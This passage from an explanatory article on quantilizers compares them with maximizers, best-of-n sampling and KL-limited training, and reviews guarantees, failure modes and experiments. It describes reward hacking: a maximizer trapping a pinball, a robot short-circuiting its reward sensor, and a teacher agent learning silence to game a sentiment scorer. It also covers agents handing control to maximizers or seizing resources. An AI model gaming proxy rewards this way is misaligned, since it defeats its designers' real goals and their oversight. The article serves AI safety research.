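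But designers can't reliably measure k by checking a few actions. Someone who examined 100 random plans from the example would miss the bad one about 90% of the time, and might conclude that there was no hidden loss and therefore that they should use a maximizer. To choose q safely, designers need an upper limit on k that allows for rare disasters nobody has seen.

### The best reply to an adversary

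Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy for this kind of problem. For the proof, Taylor assumed an adversary who knows how the agent chooses and then assigns hidden losses to the actions. The adversary can choose any nonnegative losses that average at most k under the base distribution.

Suppose some strategy S makes an action a occur t times as often as it does under the base distribution. The adversary can put all the loss on that action by giving it a loss of k/D(a). The base distribution then has an expected hidden loss of exactly k, while the strategy has

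S(a) × k/D(a) = t × k.

The worst case for any strategy is therefore k times the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any one action. If the strategy ever takes an action with zero base probability, the worst case has no limit, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the base average.

To limit the expected hidden loss to k/q, a strategy has to keep every action's probability at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score within these limits by giving the action with the highest proxy score its full allowance, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The designers still have to choose q. If the agent can do nothing without loss, it should act only when the guaranteed true value is above zero.

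Excluding the very top of the ranking would make the guarantee worse. It would avoid a loss that stayed on plan 1,000, but if the agent used plans 900 to 999 instead, the adversary would put the loss on one of those. The expected hidden loss would again be 10, and the average score would be slightly lower. Excluding the top can make sense under other assumptions, for instance if the designers have reason to think that the proxy's errors grow rapidly toward the top of the ranking.

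The guarantee depends on randomness. Carey contrasts quantilizers with agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and a measure of how closely they imitate demonstrations. Such an agent may still settle on a single action. All thousand plans in the example are equally likely, so rewarding the agent for choosing likely plans wouldn't favor any of them, and it would choose plan 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 spreads its choice over 100 plans, so no plan has more than a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen.

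Real proxy errors may do less harm than those an adversary would choose. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a case in which the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error. Their agent accepts only options that score above a threshold, much like a quantilizer with a small q. If extreme errors are rare enough, expected true value keeps rising with the threshold, and it rises without limit if true value is unbounded. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are comparatively common, expected true value can eventually fall back to the base average, leaving strong selection no better or worse than imitation. By contrast, a maximizer in the thousand-plan example does much worse than imitation because the plan with the highest score also carries the hidden loss. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to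 hold in practice, so their result offers limited reassurance.

### How best-of-n compares

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with the language model as the base distribution. An output can be selected only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which happens with probability at most n times its base probability. If hidden losses are never negative, the expected hidden loss of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound.

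But best-of-n makes less use of what the limit allows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the score of an output as its rank u among the model's ordinary outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output with rank u by

n × uⁿ⁻¹.

Best-of-10 sampling makes an output at the very top ten times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median about a fiftieth as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every output in the top tenth ten times as likely and never chooses anything below that. The average rank of the chosen output is 0.909 for best-of-10 and 1 − q/2 = 0.95 for the quantilizer.

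In the thousand-plan example, best-of-10 has an expected hidden loss of 9.96, almost the same as the quantilizer's 10. Its average score is about four points lower, so its expected true value is 81.0, compared with the quantilizer's 85.05. Best-of-n does best at n = 9, where its expected true value is 81.1, compared with 85.9 for the best quantilizer.

Drawing more samples can close most of this gap. If a program draws N outputs and picks one at random from the m with the highest scores, each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so no output becomes more than N/m times as likely as before. Best-of-10 is the case where N = 10 and m = 1. With 100 draws and a random choice from the top ten, the limit is still ten, but the average rank rises from 0.909 to 0.946, though this takes ten times as many draws.

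Both methods use only the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its square root or logarithm would not change their results. Harmful outputs at the top of the ranking can also go unnoticed until the selection is strong enough to reach them. Gui and colleagues prove that if the true values of only the top fraction δ of outputs change, the average true value of best-of-n's choice changes by at most nδ times the range of true values. If the top 0.1% of outputs are harmful, best-of-10 picks one of them about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. Good results at n = 10 therefore provide little evidence about n = 1,000, and good results at a large q provide little evidence about a small q.

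### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers who train language models with a reward model often limit a different quantity. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another on average. For a new distribution P and a base distribution D, it is

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a)).

The ratio P(a)/D(a) is the factor by which the probability of an action has changed. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the actions the new distribution chooses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions it uses by 1/q, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1. A common training method maximizes expected reward minus a penalty proportional to KL divergence.

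An average can remain small even when the probability of one action grows enormously. Suppose that people take some action once in a billion times. A new policy takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The action is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only

0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats.

If the action has a hidden loss of one billion and no other action has any, the expected hidden loss is 1 under the base distribution and ten million under the new policy. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q = 0.86, so its expected hidden loss can't exceed 1.16.

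The gap is this large because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. If the action were another billion times rarer under the base distribution, giving it a 1% chance would still require a KL divergence of only 0.36 nats. A quantilizer's limit on the action's probability would be a billion times lower.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy score while its KL divergence from the base distribution is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the base probability of a score above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, which makes the average score 2. A score above a million then has a base probability of one in a trillion. A policy that obtains such a score once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, has an expected score above 100 and a KL divergence below 0.002 nats. If these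 extreme scores are errors, the policy is no more useful than the base distribution.

When scores are light-tailed, limiting KL divergence also limits the expected score. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models rated very highly. The highest-rated string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and increased the average reward by only about 0.02. A KL limit would have discouraged this exploit, but the researchers warn that the errors of future reward models may be heavy-tailed.

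Designers who care about KL divergence have reason to prefer best-of-n to a quantilizer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compare best-of-n with a method that keeps drawing until a score reaches a threshold. For a threshold that a fraction q of outputs meet, this is a quantilizer. They prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most

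log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.40 nats for n = 10. Best-of-26 has roughly the same KL divergence as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a slightly higher average rank, 0.963 instead of 0.95. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also finds that best-of-n comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence.

However, best-of-26 can make the worst output 26 times as likely, compared with at most ten times for the quantilizer. In the thousand-plan example, best-of-26 has an expected true value of about 70.7, which is 14 points below the quantilizer's. Best-of-n is nearly ideal for limiting the average change in probability, while a quantilizer is ideal for limiting the largest change.

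The Rényi divergences lie between these two measures, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds them for best-of-n. A parameter α determines how much weight large ratios receive. At α = 1, the Rényi divergence is KL divergence. As α grows, the bound approaches log n, the logarithm of the largest ratio that best-of-n allows.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses a measure called chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio instead of the average logarithm:

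χ²(P‖D) = ½ × (Σ P(a) × P(a)/D(a) − 1).

The policy that takes a one-in-a-billion action 1% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000, compared with 4.5 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The order reverses under KL divergence, which is 0.15 nats for the policy and 2.30 nats for the quantilizer. The table shows how each method changes the probability of an action. For the two penalties, β sets the strength and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

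| Method | Factor applied to base probability | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q above the cutoff, 0 below it | 1/q |
| Best-of-n | n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the rank | n |
| Chi-squared penalty | (score − λ)/β above the cutoff, 0 below it | (highest score − λ)/β |
| KL penalty | Proportional to exp(score/β) | Can grow exponentially with the range of scores |

With the chi-squared penalty, an action that scores far above the cutoff becomes more likely than one that barely passes. A quantilizer treats the two alike. This lowers its proxy score somewhat, but an adversary then has no especially likely action to target.

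### Handing over to a maximizer

The limit on probabilities also addresses Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer or become one. Maximizing can be a good way to satisfice, but according to MIRI, it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer has to choose actions with roughly their frequencies in the base distribution, and a high score can increase an action's frequency by at most a factor of 1/q.

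Suppose people given a certain task would hand it to a powerful maximizer once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 times, even if that action had the highest proxy score. The same reasoning applies to seizing control of resources, which people given an ordinary task rarely attempt.

The quantilizer's limit covers all the routes to a maximizer together, including those that a rule against building one would miss. If people take any of these routes a total of once in a million times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 times. Its limit on the nearest unblocked strategy is therefore no looser than its limit on the strategies it resembles, unless people already use the unblocked strategy more often.

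This protection covers only the decision to hand over control. A maximizer built by the quantilizer doesn't have to act like a human, so even one handover could be disastrous. The protection also weakens as people delegate more often. If people hand 5% of their tasks to powerful optimizing software and these plans score highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may delegate half the time.

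## When does the quantilizer's guarantee fail?

The quantilizer's guarantee covers a single choice from a base distribution that the designers have reason to trust, and it assumes that effects the score leaves out can only be harmful. A working agent makes thousands of choices. Its base distribution will probably come from a neural network trained to imitate people, and some things people do have good effects that the score leaves out. Any of these differences can weaken or remove the guarantee.

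### Many decisions in a row

When MIRI announced Taylor's design, it acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an AI trades shares for ten days, and each morning it picks an action from the best tenth of what a human trader might do. Each day, the AI is at most ten times as likely as the human to take any particular action. Over ten days, it can therefore be up to 10^10, or ten billion, times as likely to take a particular sequence of actions.

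In an invented example, human traders borrow heavily on one day in ten, independently of what they did the day before, and borrowing heavily ten days in a row ruins the firm. A human would do that in one ten-day period out of ten billion. But if heavy borrowing always has the highest proxy score, it makes up the whole top tenth of the distribution each day. A quantilizer that samples from that tenth borrows heavily every day and is certain to ruin the firm, although none of its individual actions is unusual.

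The original bound still holds if each day's hidden loss depends only on that day's action. The expected loss on each day is then at most ten times the human level, so the expected total is at most ten times the human total. The bound can fail when harm builds up over several steps. A capable agent ranks a small action by where it leads, so if the highest-scoring outcome is extreme, the top tenth of ordinary actions may consist mostly of steps toward it.

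Choosing a whole policy restores the bound. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation, and the agent picks one at random from the best tenth before the first day. The chance that it borrows on all ten days is then at most one in a billion. But it also improves on the average human by much less than a daily quantilizer does. If each day's score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the days are independent, an average human earns 5 points in ten days, a quantilizer over whole policies earns about 6.6, and a daily quantilizer earns 9.5.

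Whole policies are also hard to sample, because the agent would have to write and score complete plans before it had seen how events turned out. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes building the plan one action at a time, each conditional on the ones before. For a quantilizer over whole policies, the first action should have the probability

base probability × (chance of finishing in the top fraction q after this action) / q,

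where q is also the chance of such a result at the start. At each later step, the agent divides by the chance as it stood just before that step. If borrowing on the first day raises a human trader's chance of a top-tenth result from 10% to 20%, the agent should borrow on that day twice as often as a human would.

This gives the same distribution as picking a whole policy only if the agent estimates those chances accurately. A 5% error at each of 100 steps could make a complete plan about 130 times as likely as it should be. Gillen thinks that people could write such a planner by hand for low or medium levels of optimization, but that more powerful ones might have to be learned.

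A quantilizer can also lose its limit by building a successor. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. If people rarely hand over to a maximizer, the base distribution makes doing so rare, but it doesn't make the agent prefer successors like itself. Gillen's best guess at a remedy is to penalize policies that gain much more power than a quantilizer would be expected to. A commenter on the proposal replied that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, citing then-unpublished work by Alex Appel.

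### Quantilizing over time spent in each state

In 2018, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for sequential decisions. It uses a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states and the agent's action sets the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known proxy reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The designers assume that a trusted reference policy, such as a human operator's, has an average penalty of at most k. The averages for both reward and penalty give later steps less weight.

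The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over all the penalties that fit this assumption. Kosoy proved that the worst case for a policy is

average reward − k × F,

where F is the largest factor by which the policy increases the share of time spent in any one state. If human operators let an engine run hot 1% of the time and a new policy does so 5% of the time, F is at least 5. If the policy ever enters a state that the operators never enter, F is infinite and the policy has no guarantee.

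The result no longer amounts to picking from a top fraction, because an agent can't divide its time among states as it likes and may have to pass through one to reach another. An algorithm based on linear programming can still find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting. When the weight of future steps declines at a constant rate, the policy depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. It generally has to randomize, whereas an ordinary maximizer in the same model never needs to.

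The algorithm requires a complete model of the environment, and the agent must always know which state it is in. Each penalty also applies to a single state, so to cover the ruined firm, the state would have to include how many days in a row the agent has borrowed. Designers who don't know which combinations of actions are harmful would have to record more of the history, and each yes-or-no fact they add doubles the number of states. Ten such facts give 1,024 states, and forty give about a trillion. Kosoy listed unknown environments, partial information and continuous states as future work.

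### A base distribution with disasters in it

A quantilizer can make a behavior up to 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If people commit a certain kind of fraud in 1% of cases and it scores well, an agent with q = 0.01 may do nothing else. The bound still holds, but it allows a probability of 100%. For a harm that people cause with probability p, the bound is informative only if q is larger than p, and q must be many times larger to make the agent usefully safe.

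Using a uniform base distribution instead of one drawn from human behavior doesn't help. Nearly all sequences of motor commands would make a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so if its base distribution gave them all the same probability, q would have to be extremely small for the robot to make coffee. With q that small, the bound allows harmful behavior to become enormously more probable. Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of decision rules that tend to seek power includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

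People operating the robot by remote control provide a much better base distribution. If they succeed in making coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 can pick from their successful attempts. But a quantilizer based on an accurate model of one person may have little to choose from. If the model predicts that the person will take a particular action with probability 0.99, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes that action at least 90% of the time. With q = 0.01, it may always choose from the other 1%, which could consist largely of the model's mistakes.

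Researchers have suggested several ways to add variety. The person could deliberately choose at random, though it isn't clear how to do this well. The model could instead predict what the person would do in slightly different circumstances, for example with the options in another order, in a warmer room or just after thinking of a random word. Much of what people do depends on what happens to occur to them, so these changes might produce plans the person would have been happy to carry out. They can also produce worse plans, such as leaving a jacket at home on a cold day because the imagined room was warmer.

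Another suggestion is to give each action a base probability that falls as its measured impact on the world rises, which removes the need for a model of people. The agent would then have plenty of options, but its safety would depend on the impact measure, which could have its own loopholes.

### An imitator that can't rule things out

Even if people never do something terrible, a program trained to imitate them may give it some probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied what happens when designers keep an agent close to such an imitator. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, the average measure of distance that developers use with language models. Quantilizers have the same problem because it starts in the imitator.

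Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something that people then do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the imitator gives a 1% probability to their pressing it. KL(people ‖ imitator) is then only about 0.01 nats. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite because the agent sometimes presses the button.

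More data will correct the imitator in familiar situations, but the main theorem is about unfamiliar ones. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could be generating people's actions and gives more weight to shorter programs. The theorem applies to any event E that has never happened before, such as the first email to the White House. For every program that predicts people's behavior, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows a plan with a nearly maximal score. Past data can't favor either program, because the two agree on all of it. The second program is longer by only a limited number of bits, so its weight is smaller by only a limited factor.

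Once E has happened, an agent can therefore follow the nearly optimal plan while its KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, stays below

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h).

The K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the proxy objective, v is the score the plan must exceed, h is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for the plan. A rule such as "add up the rewards" is short, and E can be simple. The last term is harder to interpret, but a designer can't count on it being large, since v can be adjusted to make the product simple.

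Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent, described earlier, relied on the same construction. It avoided unprecedented events because it assigned some probability to worlds that look normal until such an event and then turn terrible. The imitator assigns some probability to people behaving normally until an unprecedented event and then pursuing the score at any cost, and a maximizer can exploit this.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the benefit grows very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

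A quantilizer over whole policies limits damage better than a KL limit does, because it caps the probability of every plan. If the imitator gives the nearly optimal plan a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 follows it at most twice in a million attempts. But people would never have followed that plan, and the guarantee was supposed to compare the quantilizer with them. A smaller q allows the plan a higher probability, and an agent that quantilizes each action separately can multiply the probability by up to 1/q at every action.

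Some limits, such as a limit on total variation distance, do worse than a limit on KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy moves from some actions to others. An agent allowed to move 1% of the probability could move all of it to the most extreme plan available, however rare that plan was. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy objective become more likely, even if the base distribution perfectly imitates trusted people.

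They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and another program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The agent started from Mixtral's own behavior, and its KL divergence from that behavior over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. After several silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but couldn't maintain it as well. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's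 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to an event with a one in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved further than that from the people the imitator was copying. Lengthening the conversation without raising the divergence budget made silence at least as frequent, so a low average divergence per word is little reassurance.

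The experiment doesn't test the whole argument. Silence probably earned the agent close to the highest possible reward, but it is simple for other reasons, so the result doesn't show that high-scoring plans are simple in general. Mixtral is also a weak model by current standards. A quantilizer that picked whole transcripts with q = 0.1 could have made silence at most ten times as common as in Mixtral's own output.

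Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If three models assign an action probabilities of 20%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

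If the correct model is in the set, this imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. The quantilizer's bound also holds again, because an action's probability is at most 1/q times the imitator's estimate, which is no higher than the true probability. For a single decision, a quantilizer might rarely need help, since with q = 0.1 it can act whenever the lowest probabilities add up to at least 0.1.

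An earlier theorem shows that designers can make the chance of ever dropping the correct model as small as they like by keeping a larger set of models. The probability of asking for help also falls toward zero over time, because the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite. But no computer can run this imitator, and nobody has found a practical approximation. Training several networks and comparing their predictions might be a start. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks could miss the same explanation of the data.

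### Hidden benefits

The original guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are never good. If some are good, they offset the harmful ones in the base distribution's average hidden loss, which makes the average a weaker guide to how bad the worst actions are. Suppose half of a doctor's prescriptions have a large hidden benefit and half have an equally large hidden loss. The average hidden loss is zero, but an agent that chose harmful prescriptions 60% of the time would do badly, and larger effects would make it do worse.

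Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. In each case, an adversary chooses the hidden effects, and the base distribution's average hidden loss, minus benefits, is at most k.

| Limit on hidden effects | Best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit exceeds c | Quantilizer | Average score of selected actions − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| No loss exceeds c | Maximizer or imitation, whichever is higher | Highest score − c, or average base score − k |
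| None | Imitation | Average base score − k |

When c = 0, there are no hidden benefits and the original guarantee holds. Larger hidden benefits weaken it because the adversary can use them to hide larger losses elsewhere. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans with scores from 0.1 to 100 and k = 1, the best quantilizer guaranteed a true value of about 85.9. If hidden benefits can be as large as 1, the best q rises from 0.14 to 0.2 and the guarantee falls to about 81. Once they can reach 49, the best q is 1, so the designers should imitate.

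When losses have a limit but benefits don't, the adversary can assign an enormous benefit to an action the agent never takes. This keeps the average loss at k even if every other action causes the maximum loss. A quantilizer never takes actions below its cutoff, so it can suffer the full loss. An agent that will suffer the full loss anyway should take the action with the highest score. In the thousand-plan example, maximizing guarantees 80 if no loss exceeds 20. Imitation guarantees 49.05 because its average loss stays at k. It becomes the better choice when losses can exceed about 51.

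If neither benefits nor losses have a limit, any departure from the base distribution is unsafe by this standard. An agent that departs from it must choose some action more often than people do and another less often. The adversary can assign a huge loss to the first action and a huge benefit to the second, so that they cancel out for people but leave the agent with an expected net loss.

The case without limits seems closest to reality for an AI with wide autonomy. Ordinary actions can have long chains of good and bad consequences, and an agent that acts differently from people changes which ones occur. MIRI lists a similar weakness: quantilizers do poorly if the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A narrow task may fit the original assumption better, if people express everything important in either the score or their demonstrations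 and the agent does not make some large, unnoticed benefit less frequent. Carey's proofs also concern guarantees against an adversary, and a quantilizer without such a guarantee can still do well if the real hidden effects are not as bad as an adversary would make them.

### Is a quantilizer only a maximizer with a short output?

One critic on the forum LessWrong argued that a quantilizer is nearly the same as a maximizer that can output only a few bits. Picking one plan out of 2^n takes n bits of information. By this measure, a quantilizer makes a choice of

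log₂(1/q) bits,

which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 10 bits for q of about 0.001 and 20 bits for q of about one in a million.

The argument works in both directions, up to a constant number of bits. Suppose a maximizer finds the best strategy that takes n bits to describe. If a random strategy matches any given n-bit description with probability about 2^−n, then at least about that share of strategies do as well as the maximizer's. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−n chooses only from those strategies, so it performs at least as well. Conversely, suppose a program generates a long list of random strategies. For some small constant k, at least one of the first k·2^n strategies is very likely to be in the best 2^−n of all strategies. A maximizer can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes little more than n bits. The critic concluded that quantilizers add nothing to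 the older idea of restricting an AI's output, which MIRI had already found unsatisfactory.

The reply is that the base distribution determines what the bits can select from. Two bits are enough to pick one of four programs that take over a factory, or one of four attempts by human operators to make coffee. The critic assumes a base distribution that gives every short strategy a substantial probability, including short instructions for building something dangerous. If the base distribution consists of what people would do, even the maximizer in the comparison can only choose which human attempt to copy.

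Cohen and colleagues' theorem weakens this reply for learned base distributions. After an unprecedented event, an ideal Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to every plan with a short description, as the critic assumed. The coffee robot's operators would never take over the factory, but an imitator of them might assign that plan some probability, in which case the number of bits matters again.

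The measure is still useful for comparing agents. Gillen points out that the logarithm of 1/q matches Yudkowsky's definition of optimization power, which counts how many times an agent can halve the set of possibilities. If the base distribution is human behavior, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is very roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand. Gillen warns against trusting this comparison too far, because it doesn't capture how general an agent's abilities are.

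### How far up the ranking should the agent go?

A smaller q usually improves the proxy score, but *Embedded Agency* warns that the improvement may continue until a sudden failure. Armstrong imagines a graph of every action's proxy score against its hidden loss. Quantilizing works if many actions have high scores and low losses, and only a thin tail of the highest-scoring actions is harmful. Even then, a large q lets in too many mediocre actions, while a very small q leaves only the harmful tail. If every high-scoring action has a large hidden loss, no value of q helps, because the proxy objective itself is bad.

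Armstrong also considered a rule that picks any action whose score is within a certain percentage of the highest score. This rule avoids mediocre actions more reliably, since it ignores how rare the good ones are, but it is more likely to select only harmful ones. He suggested making the task easier instead. Designers who want one paperclip could cap the utility at one paperclip and leave wire and simple tools within the AI's reach. People can see that at least one safe plan would work, and there are probably many similar plans, so a random choice among the good plans is more likely to be safe.

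If the danger is mainly at the top, it might be better to exclude the highest-scoring plans too and choose, say, between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the thousand-plan example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected true value of 85.05 when one of its 100 plans has a hidden loss of 1,000. If the agent excludes the ten highest-scoring plans and the bad plan is among them, the expected true value rises to 94.55. If the bad plan is among the remaining 90, the expected true value falls to about 83.4, because each of those plans is now slightly more likely to be chosen. Excluding the top ten therefore gives a higher expected true value if the designers think there is more than about a one-in-seven chance that the bad plan is among them.

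*Explained simply quantilizers* emphasizes that the optimality theorem is for people who know nothing about the true costs except that the base policy's expected loss is bounded. A designer in that position should keep the top-ranked plans, since an adversary would move the loss to whichever plans the agent used instead.

Gillen shows what changes when the designers know more. The agent has a probability distribution over the true value of each policy, perhaps learned from tasks that people have performed and rated. The designers also have a limit B on how wrong this distribution is, on average, for policies from the base distribution. They can estimate B by testing the agent's predictions on examples that it didn't train on. A policy distribution that makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely then has an average error of at most

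(B + C)/q,

where C is a constant that keeps the error measure from being negative. The agent considers every assignment of true values that satisfies this limit and chooses the distribution with the best worst case. No one has to pick q by hand, because it follows from how reliable the value estimates are. Better estimates allow stronger optimization.

If the designers know only the average distance between the estimated and true values, the result is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's richer information, the result is often a quantilizer, but it leaves out the top-ranked policies when their estimates are too noisy. Such an agent behaves somewhat as if it ranked policies by a cautious lower estimate of their value. A policy with an estimated value of 100, give or take 60, would rank below one with an estimated value of 90, give or take 5.

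Gillen's examples are small simulations with invented value distributions and an invented error limit. In practice, a limit measured on ordinary policies would have to hold for the distribution the agent actually draws on, and the agent's uncertainty would have to grow where its estimates become unreliable. Gillen thinks this is achievable, because a rule such as "be less certain about states that are further from the training data" is much simpler than human values. The rule again requires a measure of distance that places dangerous cases far from the training data.

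Designers who knew the exact distribution of both the true values and the errors could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, without randomizing. But small mistakes in those distributions can change the best percentile considerably, especially if extreme errors are fairly common.

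## What happened when limits on optimization were tested?

Few studies have tested quantilizers directly. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ran one on a small grid in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), and Carey trained several to play three games. Studies of language models have instead tested related methods, which also keep a system close to a trusted distribution but don't sample from its top fraction.

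### A grid with one faulty tile

Everitt and colleagues study agents whose observed reward, the proxy objective, differs from the true reward in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

Without some assumption about the errors, no agent can do well in every possible world. Each world has a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor errors hide the difference. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and behavior that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the reward for being in the shower or the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

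The researchers therefore assume that at most a share c of the states are faulty, and that high rewards are common: for every level δ, at most a share δ of the states are worth less than δ. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. In the worst case, all the faulty states are among the candidates and have a true reward of zero, while the other candidates are worth exactly δ. At least a share 1 − δ of all states are candidates, so the agent's average true reward is at least

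δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ)).

The agent's guaranteed reward is highest at δ = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of the states are faulty, the agent earns at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary maximizer and an agent that tries to infer the true reward from the observed one can both end up with almost no reward.

This agent uses a score threshold where Taylor's design uses a fixed fraction, and it gives all states equal weight where Taylor's follows what people do. Giving equal weight to actions instead would not have worked. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to the faulty state and one leads to a good state. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action, and otherwise a random one, will be in the faulty state nearly all the time, while an agent that picks evenly between the two states will reach the good one half the time.

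The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a maximizer) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
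| Softmax (random, but favors high-scoring actions) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The maximizer found the faulty tile and spent almost all its time there. An agent that was equally likely to choose the faulty tile or any one of the goal tiles would earn about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilizers came close to this with two or four goal tiles. With one, they earned less, and their results depended heavily on δ, although all three thresholds admit the same tiles. Unlike the agent in the theorem, the program probably didn't choose evenly among those tiles.

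The averages also hide large differences between runs. A quantilizer that picked a goal tile did well, while one that picked the faulty tile earned almost nothing from then on. An average of 0.6 therefore means about a third of the runs failed almost completely.

### Three games with human players

Carey took the base distribution from recordings of people playing the games. In each game, a maximizer could exploit the difference between the proxy objective and the true score.

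| Game | Proxy objective | True score | Human games | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish line quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | A one-legged robot's average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance covered | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball |

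To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by proxy score, kept the top fraction q (from 0.5 down to 0.01), and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in those games. He trained a plain imitator on all the games, and trained the maximizers by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than the imitator, but those with a larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

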